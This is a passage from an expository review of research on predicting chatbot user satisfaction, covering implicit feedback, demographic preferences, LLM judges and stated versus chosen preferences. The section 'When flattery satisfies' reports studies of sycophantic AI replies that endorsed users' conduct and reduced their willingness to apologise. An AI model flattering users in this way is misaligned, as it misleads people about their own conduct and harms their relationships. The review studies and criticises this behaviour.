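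Other successors look more closely at users' behaviour. *BoRP* (2026) scores strong praise as 5, insults as 1, and a logically related follow-up question as 4, although people also ask such questions when they haven't understood the answer. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) follows the whole conversation. Satisfaction fell most when users kept pursuing the same thing while the model's replies became less relevant.

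*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods of flagging dissatisfying replies against users' own ratings. Ninety people rated 6,474 chatbot replies from 1 to 5 in Chinese conversations about recipes, gifts, travel and learning a skill. In the table, F1 combines the share of dissatisfying replies a method finds with the share of its flags that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

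| Method | Correlation with the user's rating | F1 for dissatisfying replies |
|---|---|---|
| SPUR-style rubric | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| LLM judge without examples | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| The same user's score for a similar earlier reply | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| LLM judge with a memory of the user | 0.36 | 0.37 |

The SPUR-style rubric gives only two verdicts, which puts it at a disadvantage on correlation. Using one of a person's old scores as the prediction correlated nearly as well as the best method. That method's memory includes the user's average score and what separates a 3 from a 4 for that user. The researchers also rescaled its predictions to match the user's past scores. So much of its advantage may come from knowing how strictly each person rates, as with the toxicity ratings in jury learning.

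### Silence and early exits

Most users don't say whether they are satisfied. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) looked for positive or negative sentiment in developers' messages to an AI assistant and found it in about 8% of conversations.

Suppose users' messages express satisfaction in 50 of 1,000 conversations and dissatisfaction in 30. Among the users who expressed a view, 63% were satisfied. But the true rate would be 5% if all the silent users were dissatisfied, and 97% if they were all satisfied. Neither extreme is likely, but the messages alone can't narrow the range.

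Leaving early is just as ambiguous. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg and leaves after one reply has probably got what they wanted, while someone who asks how to tell their children about a divorce may have given up. Saito and colleagues' test can't cover these cases, because a user who leaves after a bad answer sends no further message for a model to read. Long conversations are ambiguous too, since people may stay because they are absorbed or because they can't get a straight answer.

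Unreported dissatisfaction also distorts comparisons between groups. If 30% of replies disappoint users in both age groups, but younger users report half of the disappointing replies and older users report a fifth, the complaint rates will be 15% and 6%. A model trained on complaints would wrongly predict that older users are easier to please. A developer could check for this by asking a random sample of users for a rating, including those who left after one reply, though some would not answer.

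A predictor can also look better than it is if most users in the test data were satisfied. *CAUSE* reports that standard datasets for task-oriented dialogue, such as booking a hotel, are heavily skewed toward satisfied users. In Saito and colleagues' data, a predictor that labeled every user satisfied would be right 82% of the time.

Complaints can still help identify what went wrong, but they are an unreliable basis for training. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tried to improve a model using the content of users' follow-up feedback. This helped on short questions written by researchers but not on longer, more complex ones.

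### Who prefers which advice?

*Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025) examined how preferences for advice vary with demographics and empathy. It analysed more than 1,300 comparisons of answers to 100 personal dilemmas, such as whether to lend money to a relative when you are short yourself. The comparisons came from just over 200 people, mostly British, who judged answers by nine models that are now old. They also completed a questionnaire on cognitive empathy (understanding what others feel) and affective empathy (sharing those feelings).

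Llama 3 70B ranked fifth overall but in the top two among people with high empathy scores. Qwen1.5-110B ranked in the top two among people with low empathy scores. Raters called Llama's answers emotionally intelligent in 82% of its comparisons and Qwen's in 58%. Llama typically spent nearly half of an answer on the person's feelings before giving advice, while Qwen moved sooner to suggesting things the person might say or do.

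Qwen's rank also differed by up to seven places between British and American raters, but only 26 raters were American. If everyone made a similar number of comparisons, the Americans made about 20 for each model, so each model's win rate among Americans has a standard error of about 11 points. A shift of seven places among nine models could easily be due to chance. The paper suggests that greater empathy among the British partly explains the difference, but its table shows higher empathy scores for the Americans.

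Wang and colleagues then counted types of words in each model's answers. Llama used the fewest tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", while Qwen used more words related to reasoning. Of the verbs that followed "I", 56% in Llama's answers and 13% in Qwen's put the speaker in a position of authority. Llama also used the fewest emotional words, although people with high empathy liked it best. Counting words like "happy" and "sad" seems to miss much of what makes an answer sound caring.

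The abstract describes power verbs and tentative phrasing as markers that predict group differences, but the study didn't test predictions on new answers. Like HUMAINE, it ranks whole models, and two models differ in many ways besides their choice of verbs. A better test would vary how tentative one piece of advice is and ask people with high and low empathy scores to compare the versions.

### Balanced answers and one-sided verdicts

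Many chatbots answer contentious questions even-handedly, but Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) found in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* that this balance doesn't carry over when an LLM replaces these raters as a judge. They collected about 900 questions on which people disagree, or to which nobody knows the answer. The questions cover moral dilemmas, politics, customs and matters of taste, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music.

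Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, first answered the questions, with "neutral" as an option. They then judged pairs of short arguments, one for each side, by either choosing the better one or scoring each separately. All five took sides much more often when judging than when answering. They also took sides more often in debates, where two copies of a model argued and a third picked the winner.

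The answers were balanced partly because of the prompt. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for an open-ended response without offering a neutral option, it usually picked a side.

A judge that takes sides isn't necessarily inconsistent, because someone can think live and recorded music are equally enjoyable and still find one essay about them better argued. The judges gave weight to reasoning and presentation, and when GPT-4o had only one-word answers to compare, it scored both very low and became extremely neutral. To separate a judge's opinion from its view of the writing, researchers could give it several arguments of varying quality for each side and check whether one side keeps winning.

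The distinction matters less for training. Developers who reward a chatbot according to such a judge would push it towards whichever side tends to win, even if the same judge would give a balanced answer when asked directly. This effect, like judges' readiness to name winners on contested pairs, is a reason to ask a model what share of people would prefer each answer.

### What people say they want and what they choose

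Asking people what they value in a response may not be a reliable way to predict their satisfaction. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), people's stated priorities were a poor guide to their choices. Fifty people who regularly handle work email each saw 15 pairs of imaginary emails and from each pair chose the one for which they would rather have AI help with drafting. The emails varied in urgency, the effort needed to write them, the importance of the sender, and whether they were routine.

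Participants chose help mainly for emails that took effort to write. Urgency had no overall relationship with their choices, but afterwards they ranked it highest, on average, of the four factors.

| Rule for predicting choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weights based on what people chose | 61.3% |
| Equal weights | 58.9% |
| Weights based on what people said mattered | 57.7% |
| Always predicting the more common answer | 55.2% |

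The paper overstates this result by calling it a complete inversion of preferences. On average, people ranked urgency and effort almost equally (2.06 and 2.18), and the best rule got only about 27 more of the 750 choices right than the rule based on stated priorities. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on a questionnaire alone, and it is consistent with PRISM, where what people said they wanted was only weakly linked to their reasons for choosing a reply.

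Choices are also an incomplete measure of what is good for people. These participants never received a draft, so the study can't show whether help with difficult emails would have saved them time or produced better emails. A predictor could forecast choices very accurately without learning anything about their consequences.

### When flattery satisfies

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters its users too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how such replies affect people seeking advice about a conflict. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dilemma taken from Reddit, where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that sided with either the poster or the Reddit users. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their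 own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had told the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite, according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues.

The table shows the effect of receiving approval instead of disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Imagined dilemma | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
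| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the response's quality | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

People who read an approving reply rated the advice more highly and were less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dilemma, 50% of those who had read an approving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

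Flattery can be hard to notice. Stanford (2026) describes a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. The measured tone makes the reply sound like an outside opinion, and participants in the research described the approving and disapproving models as objective about equally often.

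The experiments had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell how much people liked the flattery and how much they disliked being told off. In the real conflicts, nobody had established who was at fault, and the disapproving model condemned users whatever they had done, so some users may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined dilemmas are stronger evidence of harm, although they measure what people intended to do on someone else's behalf.

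Cheng and colleagues also found no personal trait that significantly changed how strongly people favored the approving replies. If flattery pleases most groups, a detector of contested outputs won't flag it, and an accurate predictor of group satisfaction will score it highly.

### Pleasing a group and serving it

Suppose 200 people have each missed a close friend's wedding because of work, and the friend has stopped speaking to them. Half, chosen at random, receive a reassuring reply that they had to put their job first and a real friend would understand. The others receive a candid reply that the friend was probably hurt and they should ring and apologise.

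| Outcome | Reassuring reply | Candid reply |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied straight away | 80% | 60% |
| Friendship repaired after three months | 35% | 55% |
| Glad of the advice after three months | 45% | 65% |

A model that forecast 80% and 60% would be perfectly accurate about immediate satisfaction. But if a chatbot used those forecasts to choose its reply, then for every hundred people, 20 more would be satisfied that evening and 20 fewer would have their friend back. Improving the satisfaction forecasts wouldn't help, because the choice of reply depends on whether people get their friend back, which the forecasts don't predict.

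This doesn't mean that developers should override what users say they like. Someone has to decide that a repaired friendship is the right outcome, and a chatbot hears only one side. If the friend had been cruel for years, the user might be better off without them, and a developer who trained the chatbot to maximise reconciliations would be imposing a goal that the user doesn't share. Some messages, such as condolence notes, are also meant only to comfort, and don't need to challenge the reader's view of themselves.

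In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng questioned how to interpret the flattery experiments. In their reply, Cheng and colleagues accept that the right comparison depends on the role people expect AI to play. They had compared models with people who had no stake in the conflict, which is a suitable comparison for a neutral adviser. Users may also want an editor or an assistant, and the appropriate amount of agreement differs by role.

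The case for the candid reply is strongest when it is based on the user's own goals. In the invented example, more people are glad of the candid advice three months later, so a developer can prefer it without claiming to know better than they do. But this gives their later judgment more weight than their first reaction. That choice also needs a reason, since a bad evening is a real harm. The chatbot could instead ask whether the user wants comfort or a frank opinion. Many people might ask for frankness and then dislike it, but they would have chosen it.

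### Later ratings and outcomes

Researchers could check whether advice helped people as well as pleased them by asking for a second rating after they have acted on it. The wait should depend on the problem, perhaps a day for a recipe and a year for a career decision. The repeated comparisons of ChatGPT answers showed that people's judgments change even when nothing has happened in between, so researchers should measure whether ratings of one reply fall further than ratings of the other. Later ratings have their own biases. Someone who has cut off a friend may defend the advice that led to it, while someone who apologised and got no response may blame the advice even if it was good.

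Outcomes such as whether two friends are speaking again depend less than satisfaction ratings do on how people feel about the advice. To measure how advice affects these outcomes, researchers would have to assign replies at random, because people who seek out candid advice may already be more willing to apologise. They should also choose the outcomes beforehand, ideally by asking each user what they hope will happen. In a conflict, the other person's view would also be informative, if both people agreed to take part.

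*Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026) measured satisfaction alongside an outcome that was easy to check, whether people found an embassy on a map. Users of a friendly chatbot were more satisfied with the communication than users of a terse one, and were also more likely to find the embassy. But people who received plain written directions and no chatbot did best, which a comparison of only the two chatbots would have missed. The researchers had told both chatbots to reveal the route step by step and not to give away the answer, so a less restricted chatbot might have done better.

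Outcomes in people's lives are much noisier than the results of a map exercise, and the people who still answer after three months may be the ones for whom things went well. Researchers would need about 800 answers per reply for a 5-point difference in repaired friendships to be twice its standard error, and another 800 per reply for each additional group they wanted to study.
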